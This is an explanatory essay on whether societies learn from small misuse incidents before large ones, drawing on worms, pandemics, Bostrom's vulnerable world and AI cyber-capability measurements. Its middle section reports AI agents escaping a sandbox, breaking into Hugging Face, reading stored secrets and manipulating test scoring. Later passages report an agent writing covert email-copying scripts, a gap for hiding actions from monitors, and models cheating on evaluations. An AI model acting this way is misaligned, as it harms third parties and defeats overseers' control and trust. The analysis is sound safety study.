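The Morris worm and Larry Wayne Harris's plague order did little permanent harm, yet the US government responded to both with lasting changes. Supporters of the feedback argument think societies usually become safer by correcting a weakness after a small incident and before a large one.

### The case for trial and error

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument a classic form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed rebuilding a whole society at once and recommended "piecemeal" reform, which changes one institution at a time. Reformers never foresee all the effects of their changes, and if they change everything together, they can't tell which change did the damage. After a small reform, they can compare the result with what they expected, trace an error to its cause and correct it while the harm is still tolerable.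 Popper had in mind reforms that a government chooses and can reverse. With exploits and pathogens, the attacker chooses the time and size of the incident, so the argument needs further premises.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes his opening contrast between "trial and error" and "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until someone has shown that it is safe. Wildavsky thought the second approach would make people less safe, because danger and safety often come together. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run and lowers it the rest of the time. Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, describes his warning that if regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace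 it with one that nobody knows much about. He usually preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, to prediction and prevention by a central authority.

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did not change Wildavsky's mind, as he explained four days later in a letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). The accident fits his argument fairly well, because it released little radiation and, before the end of the year, the industry had founded an institute to inspect plants and share lessons between them.

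In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, however, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that people have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" where one small error could spread into a catastrophe. The feedback argument therefore covers only harms that leave a society able to respond. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the first serious misuse of a new technology will be one of these harms.

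The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about AI in detail in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone lets it make important decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They want governments to build early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report harmful events, so that people learn more from each incident. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

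AI developers use a similar argument to justify gradual release. OpenAI released four increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 during 2019 while it watched for misuse. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition gives people, companies and governments time to understand the technology, adapt to it and regulate it. The argument could still be right even though OpenAI gains commercially from releasing products. A more serious limitation is that a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, as it can one that runs on its own computers.

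### What has to be true

The conclusion follows only if six things are true:

- Small harms come before large ones.
- People notice the small harms and explain them correctly.
- The small harms have the same causes as the large ones.
- Those who are able to correct the weakness do so.
- The correction arrives before the large harm.
- Attackers learn less from the incident than defenders do.

A society may get several warnings, so missing one or two need not be disastrous. The number of warnings it can expect depends largely on how common small incidents are relative to large ones.

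### Small harms before large ones

The best reason to expect small harms first is that large attacks usually need more skill, money and preparation. Small attacks should also be more common, because many more people can carry them out. But a tool that removes the need for skill could weaken this pattern. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not show AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

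The sizes of past incidents give a rough idea of how many warnings to expect. Many kinds of loss approximately follow a power law. Choose a threshold, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 million in damage, and count only the incidents that reach it. The share of these that are at least *x* times as large as the threshold is

*x*^(−α)

The exponent α measures how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. About one incident in every 10^α is at least ten times the threshold. If α is 1.5, that is one in 32, so a society can expect about 31 smaller incidents for each large one. If α is 0.5, it is one in three, so a society can expect about two smaller incidents for each large one.

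| Exponent α | Incidents for each one at least ten times the threshold | Chance that the very first incident is that large | Chance that a correction comes before a large incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 32% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3% | 88% |

The last column assumes, purely as an illustration, that one smaller incident in four leads immediately to a correction that would prevent the large one. If *q* is the share of incidents that are large and *s* is the chance that a smaller one leads to the correction, the chance that the correction comes first is

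(1 − *q*)*s* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

The same ability to learn therefore protects a society well when α is 1.5 and poorly when it is 0.5.

Most published estimates of the exponent are worryingly low. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people, and its estimates imply an exponent below 1. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette, 2010) puts the exponent for data breaches at about 0.7, which gives four smaller incidents for each large one. It measures each breach by the number of people whose personal data was exposed, not by the money lost. With an exponent below 1, a few extreme events also account for most of the total harm, so the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones.

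*Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, instead found that data breach sizes fit a log-normal distribution, in which extremely large incidents are rarer than a power law predicts. Chroniclers of epidemics probably left out many small outbreaks and guessed the death tolls of large ones. If the missing outbreaks were above the threshold, the true exponent is higher and warnings are more frequent than estimated.

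A new technology also has few incidents to measure. The usual estimate of the exponent has a standard error of roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 25 incidents and an estimate of 0.7, the true exponent could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.0, which means three to ten incidents for each large one. Even that range assumes future incidents will resemble past ones. None of these studies measured engineered pathogens, and a more powerful tool could make every attack larger.

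The number of warnings also doesn't determine how much time defenders have to respond. Five incidents take five years if one happens each year, but only five months if one happens each month. After the anthrax letters, the United States took 17 months to introduce its register of laboratories.

### From a warning to a correction

Aviation provides the strongest evidence that people can learn from small incidents. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have reported mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. An airline can therefore learn from a mistake that hurt nobody. Few other fields have such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover.

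Defenders who notice a small incident must also work out its cause and warn others. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made much the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors understood the danger and wrote a warning, but the company did not pass it on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Causes are harder to identify when harm builds up slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that investigators can usually connect a transport accident to a faulty product, whereas researchers still disagree about which social harms social media algorithms cause.

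Defenders may also explain a small incident correctly and still prepare wrongly for a large one. In the SARS outbreak of 2003, patients were most infectious several days after they fell ill, so isolating people with symptoms helped to stop the disease. This was a misleading guide to COVID-19, which people often spread before they had symptoms. South Korea's response to MERS, another respiratory disease, shows the feedback argument at its best. After an outbreak in 2015 with 186 cases and 38 deaths, the country changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In early February 2020, it approved a COVID-19 test when it had fewer than 30 known cases.

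Whether anyone acts on the lesson depends largely on who bears the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause the difference, though four companies are too few to establish that. They accept that the market fails when companies can pass the costs of an accident to others, and they cite steamboats, mines and meatpacking as industries where regulation was needed. Even organisations that suffer the harm themselves may not act on the lesson. The Northern Lincolnshire and Goole NHS trust was harmed in an incident before WannaCry and still had unpatched machines seven months later.

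### The race against attackers

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use internet worms as their main evidence that fixing flaws can keep pace with misuse. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and patching more reliably. Governments did not have to restrict computers or the internet. Automatic tools that found flaws far better than people could were free to everyone, and defenders used them well because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

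In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that worms "completely upset" the balance for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. Much of their case for expecting AI to change the economy gradually depends on that slowness, so it gives no reason to expect gradual misuse. They rely on resilience instead, and describe governments' record on it as underwhelming.

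On 27 June 2017, 46 days after WannaCry, a more destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, using the same Windows flaw. By then the patch was more than three months old, and WannaCry had made the danger widely known. NotPetya also spread by using stolen passwords, so it could reach patched machines on a network that contained an unpatched one. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. FedEx, which WannaCry had also struck, lost at least $300 million. Defenders had correctly explained the earlier, smaller attack and had a patch for the flaw, but the patch blocked only one of the routes that NotPetya used.

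Defenders have some advantages in learning. They hold the records of the attack, they can share a repair with everyone, and an exploit loses value once its target knows about it. But attackers can read the patch and the published analysis, and they learn from a successful attack that a method works. It is unclear how much NotPetya's makers learned from WannaCry, because the exploit both attacks used had been public since April.

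### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in 2026 tested the feedback argument. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals to see their full ability. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had got out and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA é próximo* (2026), the research organisation METR estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

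| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and moves to stop it |
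| 21 July | OpenAI publicly attributes the attack to its own models |
| Late July | OpenAI begins a two-week pause in training |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause and new security measures |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent reaches the internet from a sandbox |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses this and announces a second pause |
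| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most advanced models |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the two early signals. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the dates of the attack and its detection, and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives the dates of the two disclosures. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes the two pauses.

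### Which premises held

Smaller incidents did precede the attack, which was itself far from a catastrophe. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained access to some internal data. But the agents' limited aim seems to explain the limited damage better than any strong defence does. OpenAI described them as narrowly focused on their test. Axios reports that by 19 July, agents also had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool. Attackers who wanted to cause harm might have done much more with the same access.

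Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that the company did not at first know who or what was responsible. The public explanation came five days after the intrusion was disclosed, which is quick for a cyber investigation. OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem about six weeks before the attack and again two weeks before it, but did not understand what they meant. According to Axios, OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

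The explanation also changed as more evidence appeared. In July, OpenAI thought that the models were trying to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents had been trying to manipulate the test's scoring. Both organisations had limited evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. Exame adds that the records were incomplete and so large that the investigators used other AI agents to help read them.

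Experts drew different lessons too. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers did not intend. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the company's management of its systems. The Foundation for American Innovation uses the term "normal accident", from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts are complex and closely connected. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) sees a blind spot in AI policy. These explanations can all be partly right, but the first calls for different training, the second for better management and the third for a less complex system.

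The July and September incidents involved different security gaps but similar agent behaviour. Axios reports that during one training run before the attack, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken. In September, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, an agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent looked for another way to search and eventually reached a public chatbot. Closing one gap does not change this behaviour. If the same behaviour could also cause a much larger incident, the small ones were a useful warning.

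OpenAI delayed its own work twice, which sets a company back in a competitive industry. It also informed the makers of flawed software. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia also launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share defensive tools. But most of this action followed a public attack on another company. On 27 June, when acting would have been much easier, the staff on call let the test continue.

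The new measures had been public for 33 days when an agent escaped again. By OpenAI's account the second incident was trivial, since the agent sent at least 20 queries to the chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. Detection had improved greatly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. The new measures had therefore made the response faster but had not prevented another escape.

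Nobody knows whether or when a larger harm would have occurred, so it is too early to say whether the correction has come before one. IBTimes UK quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as forecasting in September that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast may well be wrong, but it suggests how little time he thinks there is for correction.

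**Attackers learning less than defenders.** No criminal planned the July attack, so the closest comparison is between what the agents learned and what defenders learned, and the result is discouraging. Axios reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded models that had succeeded by forbidden means, which can strengthen the behaviour. On 19 July, a model in a separate test gave itself new administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Some agents could therefore build on earlier break-ins before OpenAI's staff had understood them.

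Hugging Face's defenders also could not use the leading American models to investigate the attack and turned to Chinese ones instead, according to Platformer. OpenAI later added the company to its trusted-access programme.

### How a near miss can mislead

People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one. NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. Foam struck the shuttles on many flights without disaster, and managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and all seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return. The decision to let OpenAI's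 test continue in June may have had a similar cause, since the agents' earlier misbehaviour had done no obvious harm.

A near miss also gives an organisation reasons to keep quiet. In November, California sued OpenAI, claiming that it had ignored earlier warnings and had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations as the state presents them and points to the technical reports it has published. The court has yet to test the claims. Such lawsuits can push companies to improve their security, but a company that expects one may also record and publish less, so other companies can't learn from its mistakes. The American aviation reporting system avoids some of this by protecting people who report mistakes.

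Even without deliberate secrecy, the full extent of the problem emerged slowly. On 28 July, OpenAI described a few more cases in which its models had used other people's accounts, and said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn reports that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put the number of security incidents that leading AI companies were investigating in the tens of thousands. Many may be minor, but investigators with that many cases can study only a few closely, and may miss one that resembles a future disaster.

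Repairing the symptom is tempting because it is quicker and easier to check than repairing the cause. After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety non-profit, told Hindustan Times that the big question was whether OpenAI would apply "a Band-Aid" or find the root cause. Besides closing the one gap, OpenAI abandoned the training of that model and had teams of agents attack its defences, which revealed flaws it had not known about. Yet the deeper cause may remain. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour in September, and the agent still escaped. METR and Redwood separately found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected the safeguards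 on its products, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations have not verified this.

One flaw from OpenAI's tests, in the widely used data compression program Brotli, shows that users can remain exposed even after developers fix the root cause. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version then. Users received the fix only after OpenAI reported the danger.

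A correction can also create a new problem. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in text to take control of a model.

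## The objection that advanced tools leave no time to learn

OpenAI had a chance to act before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but missed it. The time objection is that a more advanced tool may give defenders no such chance, because the first serious misuse could be over before anyone responds, or could do irreversible damage.

There are at least five ways in which this could happen, and each conflicts with a different part of the feedback argument.

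| How defenders run out of time | What would then be false |
|---|---|
| One attack spreads faster than people can react | The correction arrives before the large harm |
| Capability jumps, so the first incident is already large | Small harms come before large ones |
| Attackers prepare in secret, then start many attacks together | People notice the small harms and explain them correctly |
| Many attackers exhaust the people who respond | Those who are able to correct the weakness do so |
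| The damage destroys the ability to recover | The harm leaves a society able to respond |

The condition in the bottom row is Wildavsky's limit on trial and error, and the other four are premises from the earlier list. Any one of the five would defeat the feedback argument for a particular technology. But evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and the clearest historical example is an attack that spread too fast for people to react.

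### Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm attacked SQL Server, a Microsoft database program, early on Saturday 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. A researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, so defenders had had a fix for about six months.

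The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. The Code Red worm of 2001 doubled every 37 minutes. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which is ten hours at Code Red's speed and just over two minutes at Slammer's. Slammer took somewhat longer in practice because its own traffic clogged the networks. An administrator who heard about a worm like Code Red in the morning might still have had time to patch, but Slammer spread too fast for a warning to reach anyone in time.

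Many networks were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the infection, because the worm had already reached almost every susceptible machine. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, since its traffic was simple to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues point out that blocking a worm that used the same channel as ordinary web pages could have done more harm than the worm itself. They conclude that only automatic defences could respond fast enough.

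Slammer did its damage by overloading networks; it contained no destructive instructions. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and emergency call handlers in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals.

Slammer spread too fast for defenders to react during the attack, but they had six months before it to patch. Machines patched in December were safe however fast the worm spread. Slammer was therefore a failure of patch coverage, like WannaCry, and its speed made that failure worse because owners who had not yet patched had no time to do so once the attack began. The kill switch that saved many unpatched organisations from WannaCry was activated on the evening of the attack, long after a worm like Slammer would have finished spreading.

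Slammer's speed also did not prevent people from learning afterwards. The networks recovered, and in August 2004, a year after another worm, Blaster, Microsoft began turning on Windows XP's firewall by default. A fast attack defeats the feedback argument only if the damage is too great to recover from or the next attack comes before defenders have made such a correction.

Moore and colleagues also describe a quieter worm that stops spreading once it has infected every machine it can. They think that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. The attacker could later have used all of them at once. Spies in Mandiant's investigations typically stayed hidden for about four months, so long concealment is possible, though presumably easier in a few networks than on 75,000 machines.

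### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known account of how a single discovery could be too dangerous to learn from. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

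In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Scientists could not have kept the easy method secret for long, because others would have found it independently, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries. He thinks that, even in an optimistic version of events, attackers would have destroyed many cities.

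The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
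- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 flu combined.

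He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** States or other powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating.
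- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology has a hidden risk that causes devastation by accident, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into another form of matter.

Type 1 is closest to the misuse of exploits and pathogens. It depends on how easy and how destructive an attack is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a biological agent that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough. A society could learn from the first small bomb, but perhaps not from the first release of the agent.

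Bostrom also considers waiting to act until a vulnerability becomes visible. He replies that in a bad case the warning could be "as short as hours or days". A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain a few days later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments would need years to build the means of prevention. During the Cold War, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, although both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them.

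### Bostrom's remedies and the objections to them

Bostrom considers four general remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He rejects halting all invention, which would itself be a catastrophe, but supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He calls this differential technological development.

He thinks changing motives would do little against type 1 vulnerabilities. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take to succeed. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Halving the group then moves it down 0.3 of a step, or 5% of the range. If the range covers only three steps, the reduction is 10%.

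The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials intervene. He calculates that it would cost less than 1% of world output at $140 per person per year. He says he is not judging whether such a system would be desirable overall. He suggests that a government could build it in advance and leave most of it unused, but acknowledges that this too would make oppression more likely. His more modest proposals include background checks for staff in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

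The hypothesis could be true even if the dangerous technology is centuries away. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument therefore shows that the first incident could be devastating, but not how likely that is in the next decade.

The urn image also makes every discovery a complete surprise, whereas Bostrom accepts that real inventors get clues. He also accepts that a dangerous technology may at first require rare skills and special equipment, so several years might pass before an average person could use it. Laboratories could use that time to screen their staff, and governments could use it to prepare. This delay is much like the gradual warning the feedback argument requires.

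Other objections concern the remedies. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help a despot stay in power, and that a world government could fail everywhere at once. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some people and so enlarge the group it is meant to stop. Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes once an affordable defence exists, so universal surveillance is not the only possible protection. Cleaner air and good respirators might protect against some pathogens without monitoring people at home, but they would have to be in place before the attack.

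### Wentworth on the failure of trial and error

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) concerns AI systems that go wrong, not people who misuse them. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth argues that if this process also works for making AI safe, humanity will probably survive. He infers that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those where the process fails, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on how it might fail.

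He starts with two familiar possibilities. AI might improve so suddenly that the design has to be right first time, or a system might behave well during testing to deceive its developers. But he considers other failures more robust, and several of them also apply to misuse.

One obstacle to learning is that people hide problems without fixing them. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers remove the messages, but the program keeps failing silently. He thinks a common way of training AI has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and the training rewards the answers they rate highly, including those with mistakes they missed.

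People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. It works perfectly, and the owner shares the plans online without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. The generator is a dual-use technology much like Bostrom's imaginary bomb, and testing it as a generator would never reveal the danger. In other cases the evidence comes too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of widespread use.

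If Wentworth is right, defenders cannot count on noticing small harms and explaining them correctly. The main objection is that trial and error works to varying degrees. Feedback can be quick or slow, and clear or confusing, and researchers can often turn a problem that is too dangerous to test into one they can test safely. Microsoft's researchers, for example, ran a test that showed redesigned toxins could get past DNA screening software, and they helped to repair it. They did this without making any toxin or waiting for an attacker.

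Even if the first critical attempt must succeed, developers may still be able to learn a great deal beforehand. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers who already had a mostly controllable AI could improve it step by step until it fully accepted correction. It still predicts that an attempt to build a superintelligent system that accepts correction would probably fail. Defenders against misuse can learn beforehand through red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses. These exercises can find only the weaknesses that somebody thinks to test for, so they address Wentworth's point about slow feedback better than his point about unasked questions.

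### Comparing the speed of correction and attack

A simple calculation helps to show when faster attackers leave defenders worse off. Suppose that it takes *R* months to correct a weakness and that a new misuse capability arrives every *D* months. If defenders work on all of them at the same time, the average number still uncorrected is

*R* / *D*

| Months to correct, *R* | Months between new capabilities, *D* | Uncorrected at any time |
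|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The number of uncorrected capabilities depends on the ratio of correction time to the interval between new arrivals. When new capabilities start to arrive every four months instead of every twelve, the number uncorrected rises from two to six, but only if correction still takes 24 months. If defenders cut correction time to eight months, the number returns to two. If they cut it to two months, the number falls below its original level, even though new capabilities arrive three times as often.

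The ratio does not measure the danger of each capability. Suppose that every uncorrected capability has a 0.5% chance each month of leading to a serious attack. The chance of at least one serious attack within a year is then about 11% with two uncorrected capabilities and about 30% with six. If one of them could cause devastation on Bostrom's scale, even a small number of uncorrected capabilities would be a serious risk.

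The formula also assumes that defenders can handle any number of problems at once. In practice, *R* rises with the workload. Suppose a response team can deal with an average of ten incidents a month, one at a time, and incidents arrive at random. If an average of *a* incidents arrive each month, the average time from arrival to resolution is 1/(10 − *a*) months. That is six days when five arrive each month, one month when nine do, and ten months when 9.9 do. If more than ten arrive each month, the backlog grows without limit.

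Many small attacks could overwhelm defenders even if none was fast or severe, and response times would suddenly lengthen as defenders neared capacity. Open-source maintainers already have a similar problem with the backlog of reports from Project Glasswing.

A jump in capability is different because it changes the size of attacks, not their frequency. With the exponent of 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette estimated for data breaches, about one incident in 25 is at least 100 times the minimum size. If a new tool made every attack ten times larger, about one in five would be that large, and a society could expect about four smaller incidents for each of these instead of 24.

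### How fast AI's cyber capability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well advanced AI models can attack computers without human help. Its testers give a model tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in isolated test systems. They timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. They then calculate how long a task can be, in human time, before the model's success rate falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes on this measure.

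AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete autonomously was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two models AISI tested in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

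After the anthrax letters, the United States took 17 months to bring its register of laboratories into force. In that time, a capability that doubles every eight months grows about fourfold, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about twelvefold.

Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of general software work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found doubling times of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. Lyptus used METR's method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates came from unrelated methods.

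The measurements are least reliable for the newest models. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't measure the limit of its ability. The trend is also based on few models, though leaving out any one of them still gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, so it could compare old and new models. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI had found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than standard tests allowed. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the limit also changes how fast the best models seem to improve. According to The Decoder's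 *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI accepts that the doubling rate is partly a product of the chosen limit. Newer models also did worse than older ones on about 10–30% of tasks.

AISI has also built simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that results improved as the models used more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the model started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. AISI warns that the results do not show how the model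 would fare against a well-defended network.

In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret because some successes may not reflect the skill being tested. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, though this doesn't show how quickly the model's abilities are growing.

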